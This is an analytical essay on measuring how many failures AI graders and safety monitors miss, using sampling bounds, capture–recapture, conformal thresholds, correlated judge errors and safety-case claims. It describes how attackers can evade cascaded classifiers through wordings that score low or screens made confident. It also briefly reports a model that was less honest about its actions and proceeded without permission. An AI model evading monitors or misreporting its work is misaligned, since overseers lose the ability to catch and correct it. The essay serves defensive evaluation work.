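Legal reviewers often used samples of 2,399 documents, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), because that number gives a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting a margin of error and confidence level is just a roundabout way of stating the sample size. The 2% margin applies when about half of the documents are relevant. If a sample of 2,399 passed outputs contains no failures, the upper bound on elusion (the share of passed outputs that are failures) is about 1 in 800, or 1,250 misses per million passed outputs.

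Suppose a grader passes a million outputs and reviewers confirm 10 failures among its flags. They then check a random sample of 3,000 passed outputs and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to about 1,000 failures may remain among the million passed outputs. The grader may therefore have caught only 10 of 1,010 failures, so the lower bound on its sensitivity is about 1%.

The next table shows how many passed outputs reviewers would have to check, without finding a failure, to raise that bound.

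| Lower bound on sensitivity | Most misses allowed | Passed outputs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 90 | 32,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 238,000 |
| 91% | 1 | 776,000 |

At 30 seconds per output, one person would need about a year to establish even the 50% bound. The test is far more useful when failures are common. If the grader had caught 1,000 failures instead of 10, the same 3,000 checks would have given a lower bound of 50%.

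Without a bound, the estimated sensitivity can be badly misleading. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that the usual estimate of recall (sensitivity) from two samples, one of retrieved documents and one of the rest, is biased because it is a ratio. The bias is extreme when misses are rare. Suppose the grader caught 10 failures and the million outputs it passed contain 100 more, so its true sensitivity is 10/110, or 9%. A sample of 3,000 passed outputs has a 74% chance of containing no misses, which gives an estimate of 100%, and a 22% chance of containing exactly one, which gives an estimate of 3%. More misses give even lower estimates, so no sample can give an estimate close to 9%.

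### Sampling by the grader's score

Many graders produce a score as well as a verdict, and passed outputs that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be failures than the rest. Reviewers can check more of these near misses and correct for it afterwards, as in importance sampling. If each of n draws selects output i with probability p_i, and y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

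Estimated misses = (1/n)·Σ y_i/p_i

Estimated variance = Σ (y_i/p_i − estimated misses)²/[n(n − 1)]

where both sums run over the sample. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator of 1943. The simplest choice is to make p_i proportional to the score plus a small constant, which gives every output some chance of selection.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest uses this method every day. The sampling weights combine a risk score with the number of times people viewed each item. For three kinds of prohibited content, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about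 another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with huge weights dominated the estimate.

That simulation assumed average scores of 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for other items, so very few violations had low scores. But severe failures that a grader misses may well have low scores. In the next example, 40 of a million passed outputs are misses. Half of the misses score near the threshold, and half score as low as an ordinary benign output. Reviewers make 3,000 draws, each selecting an output with probability proportional to its score.

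| | Outputs | Score | Misses | Misses expected in sample | Each one found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 10,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 3 | 7 misses |
| Plainly benign | 990,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.03 | 663 misses |

In about 97% of samples, reviewers find only misses near the threshold, and the estimate averages 20. In the other 3%, they also find a miss that looked plainly benign, and the estimate rises by 663. The estimates average 40 over all samples, which is the true number of misses, but hardly any single sample is informative. The estimator's standard deviation is 116, no better than that of random sampling. If all 40 misses had been near the threshold, the standard deviation would have been 16.

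The estimated variance doesn't reveal this, because with three near misses in the sample it gives a standard deviation of about 12, a tenth of the true figure. Score-weighted sampling also provides less evidence than random sampling about the plainly benign outputs, because only half of the 3,000 draws come from that group. If none of those draws is a failure, the group could still contain about 2,000 misses, compared with 1,000 after a random sample.

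*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends grouping comments by a classifier's score and checking a random sample from each group. It points out that a poor classifier makes this method less efficient but cannot bias the result. The example shows how much efficiency a developer can lose when misses have low scores.

#### How well it works in practice

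Published tests show that these methods save review effort, but most of the tests involved failure rates far above one in a million. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation by economists at Australia's central bank of a text classifier with a true recall of 95%. They sampled 60 items from each of ten groups and repeated this 1,000 times. The recall estimates had a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

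Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) studied rarer targets in *Low-Shot Validation*, using image categories that made up at most 0.1% of a dataset. Their method alternates between labelling a batch of images and using the labels to better estimate how likely an image with a given score is to be a target. It matched the accuracy of competing methods with up to ten times fewer labels. With 100 labels, it could estimate F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

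Poms and colleagues sampled only the highest-scoring images, up to a limit that grew with each batch. They accepted that this could undersample missed targets, because in their tests the reduction in variance far outweighed the slight bias. That is sensible for measuring F1 on photographs, but it would be a poor choice for finding a severe failure that the grader scores as benign, since the chance of sampling that failure could be zero.

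Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine the two approaches in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide the data into groups, allocate labels in proportion to each group's size, and use score weighting within each group. For a handwritten-digit classifier with a 1% error rate, this method estimated the error rate from 100 labels with about one-ninth the mean squared error of random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, score weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combined method did better than both. In the million-output example, the combined method would put 99% of the checks in the plainly benign group, which would avoid most of the loss there but give up most of the savings near the threshold.

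A developer worried about both kinds of miss can split the budget between score-weighted and fully random checks. The weighted checks find near misses to learn from, and the random checks let the developer estimate an upper bound on the number of failures among outputs that look benign.

### Capture–recapture with two graders

A second grader can find some of the failures that the first one passed. Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count wild animals, can also estimate how many failures both graders missed. Suppose grader A finds 40 failures, grader B finds 30, and 24 of these are the same, with reviewers confirming every flag. A caught 24 of B's 30 failures, or 80%. If A caught the same share of all failures, then

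Estimated total = 40 × 30/24 = 50

The graders found 46 different failures between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another 4. Chance variation gives the estimated total a standard deviation of only about 3, which makes the result look precise.

The calculation assumes that A is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not B caught it. Suppose there are 50 more failures of a kind that neither grader ever flags. The counts remain 40, 30 and 24, so the estimate is still 50, although the true total is 100. In that case, 54 failures got past both graders, not the estimated 4, and A's sensitivity is 40%, not the estimated 80%.

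The estimate is also too low if some failures are harder than others for both graders to catch. Suppose there are 50 overt and 50 subtle failures, and each grader catches 99% of the overt ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Even if the graders' errors are independent within each class, each grader finds about 70 failures and both find the same 57. The estimated total is then 85, which implies that about 3 failures were missed by both graders, when the true number is 18.

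Several model-based graders can share the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), eight judge designs compared AI-written clinical notes that contained an error with correct versions of the same notes. They picked out the faulty note 79% to 94% of the time when it contained something wrong, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it left something out. Guessing would give 50%.

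Adding a third grader can show whether pairs of graders find the same failures more often than expected, but the estimated total still depends on how many failures all three missed. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models can fit the same observed data equally well and give arbitrarily different totals, because each relies on an assumption about the unobserved cases that cannot be tested with the observed data. They conclude that researchers should not publish an estimate unless they can justify its assumption.

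One way to justify independence is to replace grader B with people who read a random sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes this for counting infections among people who can volunteer for testing. Investigators choose the random sample after voluntary testing closes for the day, so that it cannot affect who volunteers. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives an estimator for the design:

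Estimated total = cases the existing system found + cases only the random sample found/share of the population sampled

With 10 confirmed flags and a random 0.3% sample of passed outputs, finding one failure in the sample would give an estimated total of 10 + 1/0.003, or about 343 failures. This is the elusion test again, and each failure found in the sample raises the estimate by about 333. Capture–recapture with two graders needs far fewer human labels, but only because it assumes that the graders' misses are independent, which random sampling doesn't require.

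### When another model supplies the truth

A developer can avoid most of the human labelling by treating a stronger model's judgement as the truth. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic did this to look for errors in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations with its chatbot Claude. The Clio system grouped conversations into clusters by topic, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. The investigators compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71.

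The disagreements were more informative than the correlation. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. They flagged 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

These results show where to look for misses, but they don't give a miss rate. The 31% is not a sensitivity, because some of the role-play may have been allowed. Claude may also have refused some of the harmful requests, in which case the classifiers missed the request but no harmful output reached anyone. A conversation that both Claude and the classifiers labeled harmless would count as agreement, even if both were wrong.

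To check the concern score, people rated 200 conversations, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. However, the classifiers had already flagged half of those conversations, so a score could correlate highly with the human ratings largely by separating the flagged half from the random half. The random half had only 100 conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 was a miss, there was a 90% chance that this half contained none, so the check provided almost no evidence about the cases that mattered most for finding misses. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

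Treating one model's verdicts as correct relies on the same assumption as capture–recapture. With the two graders and 100 failures above, B finds about 70, and A catches 57 of those. A developer who took B's confirmed flags as the complete set of failures would estimate A's sensitivity at 82%, but it is actually 70%. If nobody confirmed the flags, B's false alarms would count as misses by A, which could make A look far worse than it is.

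Later work mostly treats the judge as another instrument with errors to measure. Pinterest uses its LLM labeller to track a policy only after the labeller comes close to the majority vote of three human labels. People then label a random subsample of the content it labels each day. Because the subsample comes from the same sampling scheme, the error rates measured on it apply to the content that Dobi and colleagues are measuring. However, a subsample with few violations provides little information about sensitivity.

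People make mistakes too, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) stresses. A grader's measured sensitivity is strictly its agreement with the annotators. The paper shows how to correct for this if people label a share h of failures and a share g of benign outputs as failures:

- Share of outputs flagged and labelled a failure = h·sπ + g·f(1 − π)
- Share of outputs flagged and labelled benign = (1 − h)·sπ + (1 − g)·f(1 − π)

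The developer knows the shares h and g and can solve for sπ and f(1 − π). To find s, the developer must also estimate the failure rate π from the human labels. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, an error of 0.01 percentage points in g would shift the estimate of π by about ten times the true rate. The correction also assumes that the grader and the annotators err independently, which is doubtful if both overlook subtle failures.

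### Incident reports and complaints

Users can complain about a harmful answer without knowing the grader's verdict. Incident reports, such as a company's account of damage done by an AI agent, are also largely independent of the grader. Both sources can therefore reveal kinds of failure that every grader passes and that a random sample would be very unlikely to include.

User reports are also very incomplete. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported, that people do not report prohibited content they were looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Reports about AI systems probably have similar gaps. Someone who wanted instructions for a weapon has no reason to complain about receiving them, and a company may not notice sabotage in its code for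 months.

Estimating the number of misses from reports requires knowing what share of misses people report. Two confirmed reports suggest about 100 misses if people report 1 in 50, but about 2,000 if they report 1 in 1,000. Capture–recapture can't estimate this share when the grader blocks everything it flags, because users never see the blocked outputs, so no output can be both flagged and reported.

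Confirmed reports do give a minimum number of misses. If reviewers confirm three separate complaints about the million passed outputs in the earlier example, the grader missed at least 3 failures while catching 10, so its sensitivity was at most 10/13, or 77%. The random check of 3,000 outputs put sensitivity at 1% or more. Reviewers can also search the stored outputs for others with a similar request, user or wording to those in a confirmed report, and may find several misses of a kind that nobody had thought to test.

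## What does it take to lower the miss rate?

A grader that scores outputs flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold is the quickest way to reduce misses, but it causes more false alarms. In the earlier example, a model produces a billion outputs a year and fails 100 times. A grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 95 of those failures but also flags a million benign outputs, so about one flag in 10,500 is a real failure. At 30 seconds per flag, one person would need about four years to check them.

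The next table adds two lower thresholds, with invented error rates.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Failures missed | Flags | Real flags | Review time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 5 | 1 million | 1 in 10,500 | 4 years |
| 99% | 1% | 1 | 10 million | 1 in 101,000 | 42 years |
| 99.9% | 10% | 0.1 | 100 million | 1 in a million | 417 years |

Going from the first row to the second catches four more failures and adds nine million flags, or over nine years of review per extra failure caught. In the third row, each extra failure caught takes 100 million reviews.

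If reviewers can release flagged outputs, their mistakes limit the benefit. If they wrongly clear 10% of the real failures they see, a total of 14.5 failures are released a year at the first threshold and 10.9 at the second. But people overlook more targets when targets are rarer, so the lower threshold could raise the reviewers' miss rate. If it rose to 15%, about 16 failures would be released a year, more than at the first threshold.

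A developer can avoid this by blocking every flagged output without review. That worked for Ziegler and colleagues' story filter because the model could write another continuation. Blocking 1% of benign outputs would be much harder to accept in a general-purpose assistant.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer can use known failures to set the threshold. The simplest rule is to score 299 known failures that were not used to build the grader, then flag every output that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one. This gives 95% confidence that the grader will catch at least 99% of similar failures. The rule follows from the statistician Samuel Wilks's work on tolerance limits.

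This works because the threshold is too high only if all 299 known failures score above the point that exactly 1% of all such failures fall below. The probability of that is 0.99^299, or about 5%.

This is the same calculation as in the earlier test on 299 known failures, where the threshold was fixed in advance. Here the developer adjusts the threshold until the grader catches all 299. The guarantee still holds because the calculation accounts for this choice, but not for other choices made after seeing the scores, such as rewriting the grader's prompt.

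The rule puts no limit on false alarms. One failure with a very low score can lower the threshold so far that the grader flags a large share of benign outputs. If the grader scores outputs from 0 to 100 and gives any of the 299 failures a 0, it will have to flag everything. A developer with 473 known failures can use the second-lowest score and keep the same guarantee, and one with 628 can use the third-lowest. The developer has to choose which score to use before looking at the scores.

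Conformal risk control is a more general method that needs fewer known failures but makes a weaker promise. If α is the tolerated miss rate and k of the n known failures score below the threshold, the rule given in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) becomes

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The developer uses the highest threshold that satisfies this condition. Adding 1 to the numerator cautiously counts the next failure as a miss. For α = 1%, 99 known failures are enough if the grader catches them all, and if there are 299, it can miss two.

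*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds on average over the calibration data (here, the known failures) and the new case. The true miss rate after any one calibration can therefore be above α, as the table shows for α = 1%.

| Rule | Known failures | Threshold | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99 | lowest score | 37% |
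| Conformal | 299 | third-lowest score | 42% |
| Wilks | 299 | lowest score | 5% |

A developer who sets a threshold once and keeps it for a year relies on a single calibration, so Wilks's rule is the better choice for severe failures.

Conformal risk control also requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the error can otherwise exceed the target by almost any amount. Misses meet this requirement because a grader that catches a failure at one threshold also catches it at any lower one. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold moves, so it doesn't meet the requirement.

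Both rules assume exchangeability, which means that the known failures and the next real one are equally likely to have come in any order. Wilks's calculation also assumes that the failures are independent draws. Under exchangeability, the next failure has a 1 in 300 chance of scoring lowest out of 300, so the average miss rate under the 299 rule is at most 0.33%. Exchangeability fails if the known failures are more blatant than real ones, or if attackers look for wording that scores low. The grader from earlier sections could meet a 1% limit on a set of overt failures and still miss 60% of subtle ones.

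### Letting the grader abstain

A grader can also abstain when it is uncertain and leave the output for a person to judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this on judges that decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. The system accepted a verdict if the judge gave a high enough probability to either "true" or "false". Otherwise, it searched the web, showed the judge the top three results and asked again. If the judge was still too uncertain, the system abstained.

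The researchers used labelled questions to set an uncertainty threshold for each step, so that the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within a target. They tested four small open models as judges of two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The average error rate was within the target in all 32 combinations, but the judges often abstained when the target was strict. The table shows the share of cases that the largest judge, Qwen3-14B, decided when it assessed answers from Qwen3-8B.

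| Benchmark | 5% error target | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% |

At the 5% target, no judge decided more than 21% of cases on any benchmark. Web search helped a lot at looser targets. At 20%, for example, it raised the share of Natural Questions cases that Qwen3-8B decided from 7% to 82%. The investigators repeated the searches on two benchmarks three months later. Many of the pages they got were different, but the thresholds still kept errors within the target.

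The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments searched many pairs for the one that accepted the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. They warn that any change to the task, the judge or the model under evaluation breaks the exchangeability assumption and requires recalibration.

For rare failures, a developer should calibrate on known failures alone and count a miss whenever the grader confidently passes one. The error rate among accepted verdicts is misleading for the same reason accuracy is, because a grader that confidently passes everything would meet any of these targets. When only confident passes count as misses, abstaining has the same effect as flagging, since both send the output to a reviewer. Abstaining on 1% of outputs would add ten million reviews per billion outputs.

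### Combining graders

Two graders can miss fewer failures than one if the developer flags an output whenever either of them does. If both have a miss rate of m, the chance that both miss the same failure is

Joint miss rate = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, measured on failures alone. The first term is the chance that two independent graders both miss. The second is the covariance, which is the correlation times the variance m(1 − m). At m = 5%, the joint miss rate is 0.25% if the graders are independent and 2.6% if ρ is 0.5.

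| Rule | Miss rate, ρ = 0 | Miss rate, ρ = 0.5 | False flags per million benign outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 5% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Flag if either flags | 0.25% | 2.6% | up to 2,000 |
| Flag only if both flag | 9.75% | 7.4% | up to 1,000 |

When m is small, the joint miss rate is close to ρ·m, so a second grader with ρ = 0.5 can only about halve the misses, however good both graders are. In the billion-output example, the second grader would cut missed failures from 5 a year to 2.6, but it could also add up to a million false flags.

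Additional graders help less and less when their misses are correlated. The next table uses the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for paraphrased failures, with graders in place of paraphrases. Each grader has a miss rate of 5%, and the developer flags an output if any grader flags it.

| Graders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.44% | 1.8% |
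| 9 | practically zero | 0.02% | 0.64% |

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

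These figures can't be used as ρ because they are calculated only from questions that both models got wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often both are wrong. Two graders that miss the same failure always give the same wrong verdict, because only one wrong verdict is possible.

A grader may also be too lenient with models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models' answers overlapped than their accuracy would predict. They also asked nine judges to mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test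 (51% against 41%). Like Kim and colleagues, the researchers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A developer that grades one of its models with another may therefore have a higher miss rate than a test on other models' failures would suggest.

Two later studies measured the correlation between judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the reference label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the design-effect formula used earlier for paraphrases, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The first five provided 90% of that, and adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise the total above 2.6.

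All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, or 5.1%. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong about once in 25,000 questions. The beta-binomial model predicts 4.7%, which gives some support for using it in the table above. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Different prompts and a higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's answers more random) barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Many of the questions were ambiguous, but even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

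The newest models seem to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, their average accuracy was 92% and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs about safety, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

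Judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other, partly because some pairs were hard for all the leading models. Adjusting for this shared difficulty reduced the leading models' average correlation from about 0.47 to 0.28 on the general benchmark and from 0.42 to 0.19 on the safety pairs. But a developer who flags an output when any grader does still misses the cases that are hard for all of them.

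A weaker but less similar grader can be a better partner. On the general benchmark, the correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Suppose the error rates were miss rates, 8% for a leading model and 34% for a small one. With different miss rates, the joint miss rate is

m₁m₂ + ρ·√[m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)]

This gives 3.6% for a leading model paired with a small one, and 4.8% for two leading models with a correlation of 0.56. But the small model would probably raise far more false alarms, so the first pairing is practical only if flagged outputs can be reviewed with little effort or blocked with little harm.

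A low average correlation doesn't guarantee that a panel is reliable, because a few judges may share a blind spot. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of the pairs. They chose pairs where judges with a position bias had already picked the response that the reversal would make wrong. The majority vote became less reliable, even though the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

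None of these studies measured misses on severe failures, so the values of ρ are only a rough guide. It is safest to treat the whole panel as one grader and test it on known failures, which avoids having to estimate ρ. If each of 299 known failures is flagged by at least one grader, the upper bound on the joint miss rate is 1%.

### Asking the same grader again

Some misses are random, so the same grader might catch the failure on a second try. If q is the chance that one run misses a particular failure, k independent runs all miss it with probability q^k. The overall miss rate after k runs is the average of q^k across all failures.

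How much repeated grading helps depends on how the chance of a miss varies from failure to failure. If each run has a 5% chance of missing any given failure, three runs reduce the miss rate from 5% to about 0.01%. But a grader would also have a miss rate of about 5% if it always missed 4% of failures and missed each of the others 1% of the time. Three runs would reduce that grader's miss rate only to about 4%, and further runs would barely change it. A single run on each known failure can't distinguish these two graders, but a developer can tell them apart by grading each failure many times and looking for ones that the grader always passes.

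Two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two such judges. Adding the second judge to a panel helped about a tenth as much as adding an independent judge would have.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) tested repeated grading on two tasks. In one, a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to accept a wrong answer to a maths problem. In the other, a user tried to trick a customer service chatbot into revealing a password. A checker ran six times on each response, and if fewer than four runs approved it, the system generated a new response and checked that one.

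The system ran until it had approved 1,000 responses for each task. The failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6% on the maths problem and from 22% to 3.2% on the password task. On the maths problem, each approved response cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. The password checkers rejected 137 responses, only one of them wrongly.

Watts and Sokol had forecast these results in two ways. The first forecast assumed that every bad response had the same chance of being approved by a checker, and it predicted a failure rate of 2.2% on the password task. The second gave each sampled response its own approval rate and predicted 4.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate ran from 2.3% to 4.5%, which includes the second forecast but not the first. This suggests that some bad responses were consistently more likely than others to get past the checkers.

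The paper also extrapolates to a failure rate of one in a trillion. Under the second forecast, reaching that rate would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked response on the maths problem and 160 times as much on the password task. The mathematics requires at least one safe response to have a higher approval rate than every unsafe one, and Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this.

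The password forecast was based on only 11 bad responses. If one in 20 bad responses always won approval, the failure rate could never fall below about 1.4%, however many checkers voted. A sample of 11 would have a 57% chance of including none of those responses. The experiments support a roughly four- to sevenfold reduction, and the one-in-a-trillion figure shouldn't be used in a safety argument.

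### A cheap first stage

Running a strong grader on every output is expensive, especially several times. Developers can save money by having a cheap grader screen every output and pass only suspicious cases to the strong one, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent. The system then flags a failure only if both stages flag it, so the first stage's misses add to the second's. If each stage independently misses 5% of failures, the system misses 9.75%.

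Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested this arrangement at Anthropic, on graders that read users' prompts for attempts to get help with biological weapons. Their formula for the cost is

Total cost = cost of stage 1 + share passed on × cost of stage 2

where the share is that of harmless prompts, since harmful ones are too rare to affect the cost. The cheapest first stage was a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it reads a prompt. The researchers could not publish the true costs, so they used illustrative ones, expressed as a share of the main model's computation.

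| Grader | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.1% |
| Separate small models | 0.6% to 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% |
| Separate larger model | 25% |
| Retrained copy of the main model | 100% |

If a probe passes 5% of harmless prompts to the retrained copy, the total compute is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1%, about a twentieth of what running the copy on every prompt would take. Cunningham and colleagues report that the best first stages reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the strong grader alone. They think this was because the two stages made different errors, so the first stage screened out many prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged, but few real attacks.

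These results may not hold for rare failures. The performance measure covered false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, and even the lowest rate would produce a million false flags per billion prompts. Around 2,500 of the 6,500 harmful test prompts came from earlier attacks on a model, and the researchers included them only if another classifier had judged the model's response harmful. This part of the test therefore excludes successful attacks that the other classifier missed.

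The researchers also didn't test the system against people trying to defeat it. An attacker who can make the first-stage grader confident that a prompt is harmless can keep that prompt from reaching the strong grader. They suggest letting the first stage answer "harmless", "harmful" or "unsure" and passing on only the unsure cases, but this wouldn't help with an attack that the first stage confidently calls harmless. A developer could also send the strong grader a random sample of the prompts that the first stage cleared, to estimate how many of them it would have flagged.

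## What can a safety case claim from a grader's results?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to companies building the most capable models, who would have to explain why they think a system poses no unacceptable risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. The first is that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A grader matters mostly for another category, the argument that control measures are strong enough to prevent one.

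### Two claims with the numbers filled in

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent that manages files for businesses, and the failure in question is deleting stored data without permission. The agent produces a billion outputs a year. In September the developer grades 10 million of them, chosen at random, and reviewers check all of the roughly 10,000 flags without confirming any. In a separate test, the grader catches all 368 known failures. With a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the calculation is:

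- Upper bound on sπ: 3.69/10,000,000 = 0.369 per million
- Upper bound on m: 1 − 0.025^(1/368) = 1.0%
- Upper bound on π: 0.369/0.99 = 0.373 per million
- Upper bound on failures released a year: 1,000,000,000 × 0.373/1,000,000 × 0.01 = 3.73

The developer can then make two claims, both with 95% confidence:

1. In September, the agent's failure rate was below 0.38 per million outputs, or about 1 in 2.6 million.
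2. If the developer blocks every flagged output, fewer than 3.8 failures a year will get past the grader on average.

The second claim needs the words "on average" because, if the true average is 3.7 releases a year, chance alone will produce eight or more in about 4% of years.

The second claim is also far from the earlier tolerance of one release a century. If the developer graded all billion outputs and reviewers still confirmed no failures, the bound would fall to 0.037 releases a year, or one every 27 years. It would reach one a century only if the grader also caught about 1,400 known failures without a miss.

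### What the claims assume

| Assumption | Needed for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The graded outputs are independent random draws from September's traffic | both | inspect the sampling procedure and measure clustering |
| Reviewers recognise the real failures among the flags | both | plant known failures among the flags |
| Nobody used the 368 known failures to build or choose the grader | both | inspect development records |
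| The grader reads every output, and the software blocks every flag | claim 2 | inspect logs and test the software |
| The grader catches real failures as often as known ones | both | no adequate statistical check |
| The coming year will resemble September | claim 2 | no check in advance |
| The definition of a failure covers the harm that matters | both | expert judgement |

The developer cannot settle the last three with statistics. To test whether real failures are as easy to catch as known ones, the developer would have to find some real failures that the grader missed, and random checks are very unlikely to find any when failures are this rare.

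This assumption matters much more to the second claim. If a tenth of real failures are of a kind that the grader never flags, the miss rate could be as high as 10.9%. The bound in the first claim would then rise only from 0.37 to 0.41 per million, but the bound in the second would rise from 3.7 releases a year to 45.

A safety case has to make a qualitative argument that the known failures are representative. This argument is stronger if some of the failures came from real incidents, or if several teams wrote them independently. The assumption that the grader's results will still hold over the coming year is even weaker, because users change their tactics and developers replace their models.

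### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers have long faced a similar problem with flight software, for which a common target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not show that software met such a target, as did Littlewood and Strigini in a separate paper. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

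Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a record without failures is weak evidence of future reliability. If an assessor starts with no useful information and a program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. An assessor can believe in a failure rate of one in a billion after a feasible amount of testing only if they largely believed it beforehand.

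Collecting enough outputs is easier for language models, because a widely used one could produce three billion within weeks. But a developer can collect most of them only after release, when a failure could already do harm. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the grader would also wrongly flag about three million outputs, which would take one person over 12 years to review.

The count also starts again with each new version. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release because the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. A clean record for the older model would have been poor evidence about the newer one.

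### Starting from stated confidence

One reply to the 1993 argument is that assessors usually start with some knowledge, such as how carefully a team built the software or how similar products have performed. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, uses that knowledge cautiously.

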